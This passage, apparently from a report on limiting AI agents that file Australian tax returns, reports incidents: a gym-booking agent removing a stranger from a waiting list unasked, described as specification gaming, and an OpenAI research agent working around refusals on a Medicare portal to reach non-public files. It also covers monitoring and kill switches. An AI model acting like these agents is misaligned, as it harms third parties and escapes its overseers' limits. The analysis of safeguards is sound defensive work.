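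Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked the agent whether there was a way to move up. The agent removed the person in first place and then told him he was now third. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not, so that person would have to rejoin at the end of the list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* adds that Andrew then had the agent write to the gym's software supplier about the weakness it had found.

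The gym had the right rules, but its software did not enforce them. The website showed members a booking limit that the underlying system did not apply, and nothing checked that a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. An agent's scope depends on these ordinary permissions. Under the rule for the taxpayer's agent, a request must first be one that the taxpayer could make herself, and only then does the agent's scope matter. The gym's software did not check the first condition, so a person with enough technical skill could have removed the stranger too.

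A limit on the agent's side might have worked here. If Andrew's agent had been able to send requests only through software that allowed it to book one class in his name, the software would have blocked any cancellations. It could also have blocked the early bookings if somebody had entered the gym's booking period as a permitted value. This is a good reason to have both kinds of limit, even though the vendor's kind is weaker on its own.

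The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published advice about the case the next day. ASD (2026) connected it to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. Andrew had only asked a question, and the agent treated it as permission to act. ASD repeated the Five Eyes advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, and told individuals to review and approve what agents do, particularly when it could affect other people. It told organisations to scan their software for vulnerabilities and to properly authenticate the people who use their services.

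The harm fell on someone who had never heard of the agent. The A$160,500 worst case for the taxpayer includes only her own money, which is reasonable if the ATO's systems reliably keep people's accounts separate. If those systems had a flaw like the gym's, the agent's blast radius could include other taxpayers, and nobody could calculate it in advance without knowing about the flaw.

The law may not make up for a missing or failed limit. IBTimes UK notes that the relevant Commonwealth computer offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorized, and Andrew had asked only for a place in a class. No one has reported any charges.

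### The Medicare statistics portal

The gym's system offered almost no resistance. In June 2026, an Australian government website refused several requests from one of OpenAI's own research agents, which found a way around the refusals. The agent did not belong to a citizen and did not have anyone's myGov sign-in.

OpenAI had assigned the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia portal. It retrieved both public and non-public files there. Services Australia said the agent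 also wrote files to an internal server.

The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from those documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
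| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and reports it to ASD's cyber security centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. He announced it in late September and said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

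OpenAI found the incident only because it was searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began that search after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI said it spent the further month before telling the agency "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 29 September the company apologised and announced an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported.

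OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The information it did access included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI was reporting on its own agent, but the portal's design supports its account. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregated data, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. The access controls failed, but the damage stayed small largely because the sensitive records were stored elsewhere. A myGov session offers much less of this protection because it is designed to bring a person's records together.

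Anyone testing a scope check for tax returns should give the agent hours to look for a way around it, rather than one extra turn. Hagverdiyev's models had only one more decision to make after a refusal, but the Medicare agent had longer to work and treated a refusal as a problem to solve. A single incident cannot show how often this happens, and an experimental model with fewer safeguards may be more prone to it.

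On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The recommendations include making fewer government systems reachable from the internet and considering mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Officials will also explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

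None of this creates a duty yet. Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Meanwhile, the minister responsible for Services Australia has asked for the old portal's data to be moved to the government's better-protected open-data site.

### Noticing the damage

When a limit fails, the damage depends partly on how soon somebody notices. In its July guidance, ASD (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts for unusual or unauthorized behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to halt an agent mid-task.

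A working scope check makes it easier to detect an agent that goes beyond its task, because every refusal is a warning. A single refused request for a payment plan may only be an attempt to help. But if the agent requests a payment plan, a superannuation transfer and a change of bank details within a minute, the ATO could suspend its access and alert the taxpayer before it finds a function that somebody forgot to protect. An agent working in the taxpayer's own session triggers no refusals, so the ATO would have to pick out its unusual requests from the legitimate ones that millions of people make at tax time.

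OpenAI says its monitoring has improved. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. He said this had let it warn the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That is far better than 83 days, but an agent that sends one request every ten seconds can send 17,280 in that time, so for a superannuation account the alarm would need to stop the agent automatically.

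Logs help people work out what happened if they distinguish the agent's requests from the taxpayer's. When an agent has its own token, the ATO's log can show that return-helper-09 requested a transfer at 10:04. But if the agent uses the taxpayer's session, the log shows the request as hers, which is evidence against her if she disputes the transfer. The vendor may have a log of the agent's clicks that would clear her, but she would have to get it and match its times to the ATO's.

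Vendors can also search their logs for harm that nobody has reported. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Only the company holding the records can run this search, so outsiders cannot verify the result.

### What cancelling access cannot undo

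If the agent has its own access token, the taxpayer can cancel the agent's access and keep her own. If the agent is using her session, she has to sign out, which should end the session for both of them. If it has her password, she also needs to change the password and make sure the service closes any sessions already open. Then she has to look for changes that remain after the agent's access ends, such as a new phone number, a different bank account or a direct debit.

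It also leaves the agent's completed actions in place, and some are much easier to reverse than others:

- **A draft return** can simply be deleted.
- **A payment plan** can be cancelled or adjusted, though any instalments already paid have gone to the ATO.
- **A superannuation transfer** might be stopped if an alert reaches her before the old fund has moved the money. After that, getting the money back may not bring back the insurance.
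- **Copied records** stay copied. Services Australia can fix or close its portal, but that does not retrieve the files that OpenAI's agent read.

An agent may be unable to undo a problem it caused. Andrew's agent could remove a stranger from the waiting list but not put them back, so it was up to the gym to fix the mistake. A service that accepts requests from agents therefore needs staff who can reverse those requests, and a delay before the most serious ones take effect. For superannuation, even a one-day delay with an alert to the taxpayer's phone would probably help her more than a perfect log.

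All of this depends on somebody telling the person affected. IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone had told the gym member why the booking disappeared. According to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*, OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to do so. The obligations the government is considering, as Bot Mutiny lists them, include rapid notice to the Australian government but do not mention notice to the people whose accounts an agent has changed.

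## Damage within the permitted task

The taxpayer's agent can do in-scope damage, which is harm done by actions that the scope permits, even if it has its own access token, it cannot use her session, and the scope check never makes a mistake. This is because the agent needs the same permissions to lodge a false return as to lodge a true one.

### Four harms that pass the check

The scope drawn up for her earlier limits which figures the agent can enter and which account it can name. A cruder scope might list only the actions and the income year, which would let the agent harm her in at least four ways.

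| What the agent does | Why the scope check passes it |
|---|---|
| Leaves out A$4,000 she earned in cash | The agent may prepare and lodge the return, and leaving something out takes no extra permission |
| Claims A$40,000 for work boots | The deductions are part of the return it may prepare |
| Enters a stranger's bank account for the refund | The return has its own field for the account, so the agent does not have to change her ATO profile |
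| Sends her income details to a stranger | The agent may read them, and it sends them by email or through a website that the ATO does not control |

Missing income and wrong deductions will mostly be honest mistakes. A stranger's account number more likely means that planted text has misled the agent.

Under the cruder scope, her losses are no longer capped at A$2,500, because a false return can claim more than the refund she is due. Suppose each extra dollar of deductions cuts her tax by 30 cents. The claim for boots then adds A$12,000 to her refund, which becomes A$14,500. The ATO keeps A$8,000 for her old debt and pays A$6,500 into the stranger's account. When the ATO later rejects the claim, she owes A$12,000. A correct return would have left her owing A$5,500, so she is A$6,500 worse off before interest and any penalty.

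Invented deductions can at most recover the tax she has already paid. A false credit for tax withheld by an employer has no such limit, because each invented dollar of credit adds a dollar to the refund. In one such case, the Inspector-General of Taxation and Taxation Ombudsman (IGTO, 2024), now called the Tax Ombudsman, reported that a fraudster received a A$46,000 refund in another man's name and that the ATO had not matched the withholding credits on the return with the employer's reports.

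A leak does her no immediate harm, but her income history and tax file number could later help a criminal pose as her, and she may never learn where the criminal got them.

### How often AI models get a return wrong

In July 2025, the American company Column Tax published *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee et al., 2025), an early test of AI models on whole tax returns. Each model received every fact it needed for 51 fairly simple US federal returns, and the test compared the main lines of its answers with the output of ordinary tax software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got all of those lines right in 32% of its attempts.

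Some of the mistakes were tiny. In one return, Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax as US$2,789 when the official table gives US$2,792, because it applied percentage rates where the instructions require the table. If amounts within US$5 of the right figure had counted as correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored 52%. Other mistakes were more serious, such as wrong decisions about who qualifies for a credit. Most individual lines were right, but one wrong line often made the lines that depended on it wrong too.

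Those models are now old. Han, Takashima and colleagues (October 2026) reported results in *Law And Order* for newer models on returns for the 2025 tax year, using the same strict scoring.

| Model | Returns fully correct, working alone | Returns fully correct, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

Web search probably helped by supplying 2025 rules that the models had not learned. The two tests cover different tax years, so the small rise from 32% to 40% is not a fair measure of progress. Even with search, the best model made at least one error in a third of the returns.

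Both tests gave the model all the facts at the start, which a real taxpayer rarely does. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, is closer to the agent's job. It has 55 synthetic returns for the 2025 tax year and gives each agent only part of the information. The agent must notice what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what she is asked. The agent also gets a fixed collection of official guidance, a set of blank forms and 30 minutes. An accountant reviewed all 55 cases and the correct answers.

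Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of returns, the best score of the nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final result most often, in 81.8% of returns, but still got it wrong in nearly one in five.

Mistakes accumulate as an agent prepares a tax return. *Realm*, the AI company micro1's own test of complete US returns, found that three models from early 2026 passed about 50% of the checks on figures they only had to copy from a document, about 40% of those on intermediate totals, and 23% of those on final amounts such as the refund.

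None of these tests used Australian returns, which differ in ways that should help an agent. Bock and colleagues explain that the American tax agency does not calculate the tax in advance, so the taxpayer's software has to. The ATO calculates it from the figures in the return, so an Australian agent could not make the US$3 mistake with the tax table. The ATO also pre-fills most people's income.

The agent still has to find income that the ATO does not already know about and decide which deductions the law allows. The American results are less encouraging on deductions. In *TaxLab*, Claude Opus 5.5 made errors on the medical and dental deduction at 5.2 times its average rate. A simple Australian return is probably easier than most of these test cases, but an agent may still get the deductions wrong.

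### What fraudsters did with the same powers

Fraud committed by people, without AI agents, has already shown the damage someone can do with the power to lodge a tax return and choose where the refund goes. Government News reported that criminals used stolen identity details to create new myGov accounts and link them to other people's ATO records. They then lodged false returns and claimed the refunds.

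From July 2021 to the end of February 2023, the ATO cancelled more than 37,000 tax returns and business activity statements in the names of more than 15,000 people, according to iTnews' *ATO attackers filed $557 million in false claims*. They were worth A$557.8 million in total, or about A$15,000 each. The ATO released the figures after a freedom of information request by the ABC.

The amount the ATO lost is unknown because it cancelled some of the claims before it paid them. The ATO was also unsure how much of the total came from wrongly linked myGov accounts. Some reports treat the whole amount as stolen, though iTnews is more careful. Biometric Update, for example, describes A$237 million as taken in the first year and A$320 million in the second, and Nicholls, in *How the $500 million ATO fraud highlights myGov identity flaws*, writes that the ATO paid out more than half a billion dollars.

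Nicholls adds that most payments were below A$5,000 and that the ATO's monitoring did not flag them. An agent that redirected an ordinary A$2,500 refund could also escape notice.

The Tax Ombudsman invited people to describe their experience of this fraud, and reported that more than half of the submissions involved a changed bank account, a refund the ATO failed to stop and an estimated fraud of over A$10,000. The taxpayer or her tax agent usually noticed the fraud, not the ATO. People with large losses are the most likely to write in, so these cases may be worse than average.

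IDM's *ATO Warns of Identity Theft Surge* recounts that when victims reported losses, some above A$14,000, the ATO replied that its systems were secure and that nobody had compromised them. That can be true despite the losses, because the lodgment system accepted false returns from anyone who appeared to be the account holder, so the fraudsters did not have to break into it.

In June 2026, the ATO made it harder to link its services to a myGov account, partly by asking more security questions (Tse, 2026, *ATO updates myGov linking process to combat fraud*). That should keep out more strangers, but it would make no difference to an agent that the taxpayer herself has authorised.

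### One fault in 100,000 returns

Suppose 100,000 people use the same agent, and a faulty update costs each of them A$2,500. The damage comes to A$250 million, although the agent never left its scope. That many users is plausible, since 100,000 is less than half a percent of the 21.5 million lodgments the ATO received in 2024–25. Information Age reported that 7% of just over 1,000 Australians and New Zealanders surveyed in 2025 had used some kind of AI help to file their returns.

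Average damage understates the danger of shared faults. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each agent has a 4% chance of lodging a return that wipes out a A$2,500 refund. If the 100,000 agents make their mistakes independently, about 4,000 returns go wrong and the damage is about A$10 million, rarely more than A$500,000 above or below that. If there is instead a 4% chance of a single fault that affects everyone, the average is still A$10 million, but the actual damage is either nothing or A$250 million.

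Han and colleagues found a fault of this sort. Besides asking models to complete returns, they had models turn the tax forms into a program that calculated every return in the same way. GPT-5.5 wrote a program for the 2024 tax year that made a mistake on the refund line. The program got 91% of all cells right, but the mistake caused an error in every return that was due a refund, and only 35% of returns were fully correct.

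A program can also be far more accurate than a model that works out each return from scratch. The best programs written with GPT-6 got every test return right for both 2024 and 2025. The comparison may not be exact because, judging by the percentages, the 2025 tests seem to have used 50 returns for the models working alone and 40 for the programs. Still, a vendor has a good reason to use a program for the calculations, since accountants can test it before anyone relies on it.

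A shared fault can survive testing. The test returns covered only about 73% of the alternative paths through the forms, so a rule that applies to few people could be wrong without affecting the score. Han and colleagues compared 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program and found six errors in the model's work and one in the reference. The reference used a figure of US$400,000 for widowed taxpayers where the instructions give US$200,000.

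The fault could also come from outside the agent. If a criminal hid an instruction in the receipts of a large online shop, every agent that read one would receive the same instruction.

### Which remedy fits which harm

Most of the remedies protect against one or two of these harms and do little about the rest.

| Remedy | What it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Locking the refund to the account on file | Redirected refunds | Wrong figures |
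| A cap on deductions and on the refund | Inflated claims | False claims below the cap; missing income |
| Comparison with pre-filled data | Missing wages and interest; false withholding credits | Cash income; most false deductions |
| The taxpayer's approval of the final return | Mistakes she would recognise | Mistakes she does not read or understand |
| Delayed refunds | Theft; overclaims by many users at once | Anything that nobody looks for during the delay |
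| A limit on lodgments per vendor | The size of a shared fault | A fault that comes to light only after the last return |
| Amendment | Wrong figures | Refunds already in a thief's account |

No remedy in the table stops a leak. Preventing one requires showing the agent less data. The ATO could hide most digits of her tax file number, since the agent doesn't need them to add up receipts. The vendor could also run the agent in software that lets it connect only to the ATO and her receipts folder.

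Locked bank details are the best protection against theft because they work even if an attacker completely controls the agent. In *Tax identity fraud*, the Tax Ombudsman calls changing the bank details a fundamental step in obtaining fraudulent refunds. By 30 June 2026, the ATO had built a way for people to approve high-risk account changes in its app, although final sign-off was still to come, according to the Tax Ombudsman's *Summary of implementation status at 30 June 2026* (2026).

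That approval would help against an agent only if the ATO asked for it when a return contains a new account number, as well as when someone edits the profile. iTnews reported in April that the app can also alert the taxpayer to account changes and let her lock her account.

The ATO says it also checks bank accounts against data from the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange to look for those that criminals use to move stolen money. This helps only if an account has already aroused suspicion. The ATO plans to verify taxpayers' bank details with the banks as well, but does not expect to finish until the June quarter of 2029.

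**Value caps** reduce the most she could lose. With her A$2,000 limit on deductions and a tax rate of 30 cents in the dollar, invented deductions could add at most A$600 to her refund. But the limit doesn't apply to income, so leaving out A$4,000 of cash earnings would still add A$1,200. A separate cap on the refund would limit both kinds of error, but it would also stop some honest returns in a year when her circumstances change.

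**Comparison with pre-filled data** catches the largest false claims. If the employer has reported A$9,000 in withheld tax, the ATO can refuse a return that claims A$50,000. The scope already sets a similar limit by restricting the agent to income as reported. The comparison can't check cash earnings, or whether the taxpayer bought boots and wore them to work, because the ATO has no matching records.

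To check deductions, the ATO relies partly on models that compare each claim with those of taxpayers who have similar incomes and occupations. The models prompt people to check unusual claims while they are filling in their returns. Fish said that the ATO issued more than 720,000 of these prompts in 2024–25 and protected an estimated A$62.5 million in revenue, or about A$87 per prompt. People who saw a prompt were more likely to review and adjust their returns, but they were free to ignore it.

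An agent that fills in the form would receive the prompt instead of the taxpayer. It might correct the claim or decide that the claim is fine, and the taxpayer would never know that the ATO had questioned it. The ATO should therefore repeat any unresolved prompt on the screen where she approves the return. Prompts can also miss errors that many returns share. If a popular agent gives thousands of nurses the same false deduction, the claim may begin to look normal for a nurse.

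**Delayed refunds** give people time to notice problems. The ATO reports that it has finished its work on holding high-risk refunds until it has adequately verified the bank account. A delay could also let it compare all the returns from one agent before it pays any of them. Holding every refund for weeks would be hard on people who need the money, so it makes more sense to delay refunds that are unusually large, go to a new account, or were claimed by an agent whose returns have started to change.

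**A limit on lodgments per vendor** caps the damage from an undetected fault. The total damage is the loss per return times the number of returns lodged before someone stops the agent. If the ATO accepted 5,000 returns a day from one vendor and staff found the fault after three days, the damage would be A$37.5 million instead of A$250 million. All 100,000 users could still lodge within 20 days. The limit should drop again after each update, since any update can introduce a new fault. The limit works only if the agents identify themselves with tokens.

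Amendment works well when the agent has claimed too little, but when it has claimed too much, amendment turns the excess into a debt. Amendment is also slow when there are many errors, because Fish promised that a person will always make decisions that adversely affect taxpayers' rights, and 100,000 overclaims would require many such decisions.

### Approving without reading

Many of these arrangements end with the taxpayer approving the return. If she taps "Approve" without looking, her approval still stops the agent from changing the return afterwards, but it doesn't protect against a mistake already in the draft.

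A rough calculation shows how much the reading matters. Let *e* be the share of returns with a wrong result, *r* the share of people who read the final screen, and *d* the share of mistakes that a reader notices. The share of returns that are still wrong after approval is:

***e* × (1 − *r* × *d*)**

Suppose *e* is 18%, about the rate for the best agent in *TaxLab*, which leaves 18,000 wrong returns among 100,000 users. If nobody reads, all 18,000 go through. If 60% of people read and notice three mistakes in ten, 14,760 still go through. If everyone reads but still notices only three in ten, 12,600 do. The values of *r* and *d* are guesses, but the formula shows that persuading people to read achieves little if they cannot recognise a mistake.

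The taxpayer would recognise some mistakes at once, such as A$40,000 for boots or an employer she has never worked for. She is much less likely to notice that the agent has applied the wrong rule to her phone bill, since not knowing those rules is why she asked for help. Fish lists over-reliance among the ATO's own AI risks, and describes it as the temptation to assume that an answer is correct because a system produced it. The taxpayer faces the same temptation when the agent gives her a neat return with a welcome refund.

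A better approval screen would draw her attention to a few figures. It could leave out those that match the pre-filled data and ask about the others one by one: "You told the agent about A$4,000 in cash earnings. The return does not include them. Is that right?" The ATO's prompts work on the same principle and seem to make people look again.

That question can be asked only once the conflict has been detected, and the model that prepared the return may not flag it. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into short US tax cases, for example by stating that a couple filed jointly and also that they filed separately. They told six models to calculate the tax, or to return no answer if the facts did not settle it. The four most accurate models gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time, with no sign that anything was wrong.

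Sadowski and Chudziak then gave the same models the same cases in a separate request, which asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent. The four models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. When the researchers used this second request to block doubtful answers, the six models lost at most about five percentage points of accuracy on sound cases. The models could not explain their answers or ask questions, so a real agent might do better at the first attempt. But a second check adds only one request per case, and it would give the taxpayer specific findings to read.

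None of this helps someone determined to tap through every screen without reading. The locked bank account, the caps and the comparison with pre-filled data still protect her, because they work however little attention she pays. The ATO should therefore not treat a tap on "Approve" as a substitute for any of them.

### Who is liable for a wrong return

The taxpayer is responsible for her return even when an AI tool prepared it, so she has to pay any missing tax, usually with interest, and she may face a penalty. Whether she could recover the money from the agent's vendor would depend on her contract and on consumer law.

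A registered tax agent would give her more protection. Under Australian law, a taxpayer who gives a registered agent all the relevant information is generally safe from penalties for a false statement caused by the agent's carelessness, though she still owes the tax. This protection doesn't apply when an unregistered AI product makes the same mistake.

Australia's Tax Agent Services Act 2009 requires anyone who provides a tax agent service for a fee or other reward to register. Such a service includes working out a person's tax liability, advising her on it or dealing with the Australian Taxation Office for her, when she can reasonably be expected to rely on the work. A tax practice that charges her must therefore register, but a brother who helps with her return for free need not. The practice remains responsible for the return if its staff use an AI agent to draft it.

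It is less clear whether a company that sells an AI agent directly to taxpayers must register as a tax agent. An AI agent that decides which deductions a taxpayer can claim, and then lodges the return for a fee, looks much more like a tax agent than software that adds up figures the user has chosen does. The AI agent cannot register, because it is neither a person nor a company, so any duty to register would fall on the vendor.

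Sharing a sign-in could weaken her position further if the refund is stolen. The ATO tells people never to share their myGov sign-in details with anyone, including a registered tax agent. It asked the taxpayer in the A$46,000 case to repay the refund. He had disclosed that he shared his myGov details, and the ATO concluded that he was not a victim of tax identity fraud. The IGTO criticised the ATO for reaching that view without seeking any information. One case does not settle how the ATO would treat a person who gave her sign-in to an AI agent, but she could not count on being treated as a victim.

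## How a lodged return changes superannuation, debts and benefits

When the taxpayer's agent lodges her return, the agencies use the income figure in it to recalculate her student loan repayment, her family payment and any child support. They may also use her refund to pay a debt, or pay money into her superannuation. The scope bars the agent from making these changes itself, but it doesn't prevent them, because the agent's only request is to lodge the return, which the scope permits. A knock-on effect is a change to superannuation, debts or benefits that follows from a lodged return without further action by the agent.

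### Where the income figure goes

Student loans are the simplest case because the ATO handles both the loan and the return. For 2025–26, a borrower must repay 15 cents for each dollar of income between A$67,000 and A$125,000, according to the ATO's *Study and training loan repayment thresholds and rates* (2026). The lower threshold rises to A$69,528 for 2026–27. To calculate this income, the ATO starts with taxable income and adds items such as fringe benefits, investment losses and some superannuation contributions.

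Family Tax Benefit takes longer to change. During the year, Services Australia pays each family based on the family's estimate of its income. After the year ends, the agency "balances" the payments by comparing that estimate with the family's actual income. For most families the actual figure comes from tax returns, and the ATO can take up to 28 days after the notice of assessment to send it, as Services Australia's *Balancing your family assistance payments* (2026) explains. The family then gets a top-up, no change or a debt. In a couple, both incomes count, so a mistake by one partner's agent can create a debt for the other.

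Staff have little discretion to overlook that debt because Services Australia has a legal obligation to recover overpayments, according to its *Reconciliation of family assistance payments*.

Child support also depends on the ATO's income figure. When the ATO issues an assessment, the income passes automatically to the parent's child support record, according to Services Australia. The formula uses both parents' incomes, so if a father's agent leaves out some of his income, the mother may get less money for their child, even though she never used an agent and cannot see his return.

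A change in child support can then alter Family Tax Benefit (FTB) Part A, the larger part of the benefit for many families. Under Services Australia's *Income test for FTB Part A*, each dollar of child support above a set amount reduces Part A by 50 cents until the payment reaches a base rate. For a single parent with one child, the set amount was A$2,003.85 in 2025–26 (Department of Social Services, 2025).

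The least obvious effects of a lodged return are on superannuation. The government pays up to A$500 a year into the funds of lower earners who add their own money. For 2025–26, this co-contribution shrinks once income passes A$47,488 and stops at A$62,488, according to the software company MYOB. If a shop worker on A$65,000 has made such a contribution and her agent leaves out A$10,000 of her income, she could receive a payment she isn't entitled to. An extra tax called Division 293 applies when a person's income and before-tax contributions together exceed A$250,000. An agent could trigger that tax by overstating income, even if it never opens the "Super" menu.

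### Where the refund goes

The scope stops the taxpayer's agent from making a payment on her tax debt, but lodging the return has the same effect because her A$2,500 refund goes towards the debt. That is a problem if she was counting on the refund for rent.

Services Australia can also take a tax refund to pay an overdue child support debt, and it tells people who would suffer hardship to call before they lodge. An agent that lodges the return as soon as it finishes leaves them no chance to make that call. When Services Australia takes a former customer's refund for a Centrelink debt, it sends a letter of explanation afterwards, and the deduction appears on the tax assessment as "Credit offset to Centrelink".

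After the government reduced student loan balances, some accounts went into credit. The accounting firm Horizon Group told clients that the ATO would apply such a credit to tax and other Commonwealth debts before refunding any of it.

The agent cannot change these rules, but it can warn the taxpayer. Before she approves the return, it should tell her how large the refund is and who is likely to receive it.

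### A mistake of A$10,000

Suppose the taxpayer is a single parent with an eight-year-old and receives no child support. Her correct income for 2025–26 is A$76,800, which is also the estimate she gave Centrelink. In one version, the agent counts A$10,000 of wages twice, and in another it leaves out A$10,000. In both, she approves the return without noticing the error.

The tax figures below use the ATO's *Tax rates* (2025). Under those rates, she pays 30 cents in the dollar on income between A$45,000 and A$135,000, plus a 2% Medicare levy. Part A starts at A$5,927.60 a year for a child under 13 and falls by 20 cents for each dollar of income over A$66,722. She can also get a supplement of A$938.05 after balancing, but only if her income is A$80,000 or less.

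| 2025–26 | Correct: A$76,800 | Too high: A$86,800 | Too low: A$66,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | A$13,828 | A$16,828 | A$10,828 |
| Medicare levy | A$1,536 | A$1,736 | A$1,336 |
| Student loan repayment | A$1,470 | A$2,970 | A$0 |
| Family Tax Benefit Part A | A$3,912.00 | A$1,912.00 | A$5,912.00 |
| Part A supplement | A$938.05 | A$0 | A$938.05 |

With the extra A$10,000, Part A comes to A$5,927.60 − 0.20 × (A$86,800 − A$66,722), or A$1,912. She received A$3,912 during the year, so she now owes A$2,000, and she also misses out on the supplement.

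Her tax and Medicare levy rise by A$3,200 and her student loan repayment by A$1,500. Including the A$2,938.05 she loses in family payments, the mistake costs her A$7,638.05. The A$1,500 reduces her loan balance, but she still has to pay it.

The worst case of A$2,500 calculated earlier for a scoped agent was therefore too low. That figure included the refund but none of the other amounts that depend on the same return. In this example, her A$2,500 refund becomes a bill of A$2,200. With her existing debt, she owes the ATO A$10,200, when a correct return would have left A$5,500.

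Services Australia can then start collecting the A$2,000 debt. Part B, the other part of the benefit, does not change, because a single parent can get the maximum rate on an income of up to A$120,007, according to Services Australia's *Income test for FTB Part B*. But the agency can put her Part B supplement of A$459.90 towards the debt. It can recover the remaining A$1,540.10 in other ways, including from a tax refund.

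If the agent instead leaves out A$10,000 of her income, her refund grows by A$4,670 to A$7,170, all of which goes towards her tax debt, and Services Australia pays her a A$2,000 top-up. When the ATO later finds the missing income, it adds the A$4,670 back to her tax debt, and the top-up, which she has probably spent, becomes a Centrelink debt. She may also owe interest and a penalty.

Much smaller mistakes can matter near the A$80,000 limit. Suppose a parent earns A$80,030 and spends A$50 on protective gloves for work. If her agent overlooks the gloves, her income stays above the limit. She pays A$16 more in tax and Medicare levy and loses the supplement, which is A$938.05 for one eligible child or A$1,876.10 for two. An agent that ignores small deductions to save time could therefore cost her far more than the extra tax.

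Not lodging can also be expensive. Services Australia gives families until 30 June 2027 to confirm their income for 2025–26, and an extension from the ATO does not move that date. If the taxpayer's agent stalled and she missed the deadline, she might have to repay all of that year's family benefit, which is A$7,430.60 in this example. But Services Australia also advises families to wait until late July to lodge, when the ATO has pre-filled most of their information. A scope for tax returns should therefore have a start date as well as an end date.

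### Undoing the mistake

The agent needed only one permission to cause all these changes. It has none of the permissions needed to reverse them.

| Effect of the extra A$10,000 | What corrects it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and loan repayment too high | An amended return | The taxpayer, then the ATO |
| Family payment debt and lost supplement | A new balancing with the right income | Services Australia, possibly after a formal review |
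| Wrong child support, if she has a case | A decision on whether the amended income counts, and from what date | Services Australia's child support staff |
| A tax bill she can't pay at once | A payment plan until the ATO corrects the assessment | The taxpayer and the ATO |

She could give the agent permission to make one amendment, limited to restoring the wages her employer reported. That would be sensible, and it would deal with the tax and the loan repayment. The scope would still bar the agent from asking Centrelink to review the debt or from setting up a payment plan, so she would have to do those things herself.

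Child support is the hardest part to correct. If the ATO amends a tax assessment before child support staff use it, the staff use the amended income, according to the Department of Social Services' *2.4.4.30 Amended tax assessments*. If the ATO amends it later, the amended income counts only in certain circumstances. At Services Australia, one grade of officer can amend a child support assessment after a tax amendment, but a different officer must authorize backdating in special circumstances.

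Services Australia also considers how promptly a parent acted, and has a process for certain cases in which the parent did not seek an amended tax assessment promptly. A parent who trusts her agent and finds the mistake a year later could therefore have to explain the delay.

The date of a late return can affect a child support assessment. In an example from the Department of Social Services, a man had not lodged a return, so the agency assumed he earned A$40,000. His return arrived almost a year into the child support period and showed an income of A$43,000, and the agency applied the higher figure from the start of the period. In other cases, new income information changes child support only from the day after the agency amends the assessment. A parent who corrects the figure can therefore still have months of payments at the wrong rate.

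### A deduction that starts with a notice to the fund

Most deductions need only a receipt and an entry in the return. The deduction for personal superannuation contributions also needs a step outside the tax system, which the agent is not permitted to take under its scope.

Suppose the taxpayer paid A$3,000 of her savings into her superannuation fund during the year. She may be able to deduct it, but she must first send the fund a notice of intent stating how much she plans to claim. According to the ATO's *Personal super contributions* (2024), the fund must confirm in writing that it has received a valid notice before she claims the deduction.

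The deduction would save her A$960 in income tax and Medicare levy. Once she gives notice, the fund has to pay 15% tax on the contribution, or A$450, so she would be A$510 better off overall. Her student loan repayment and family payment stay the same because the calculations for both add the deducted A$3,000 back to her income as a reportable superannuation contribution. Services Australia (2026) lists these contributions as part of family income.

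An agent that cannot deal with her fund has three options:

- **It can leave the claim out.** If she has already sent the notice and the fund has acknowledged it, she can amend the return later. If she hasn't, the omission is permanent, because the deadline for the notice is the day she lodges or the end of the following income year, whichever comes first. Lodging closes off the claim.
- **It can make the claim anyway.** The deduction exceeds the A$2,000 that the agent may claim without asking, so she would have to approve it. Her approval would get the claim past the scope check but would not make it valid.
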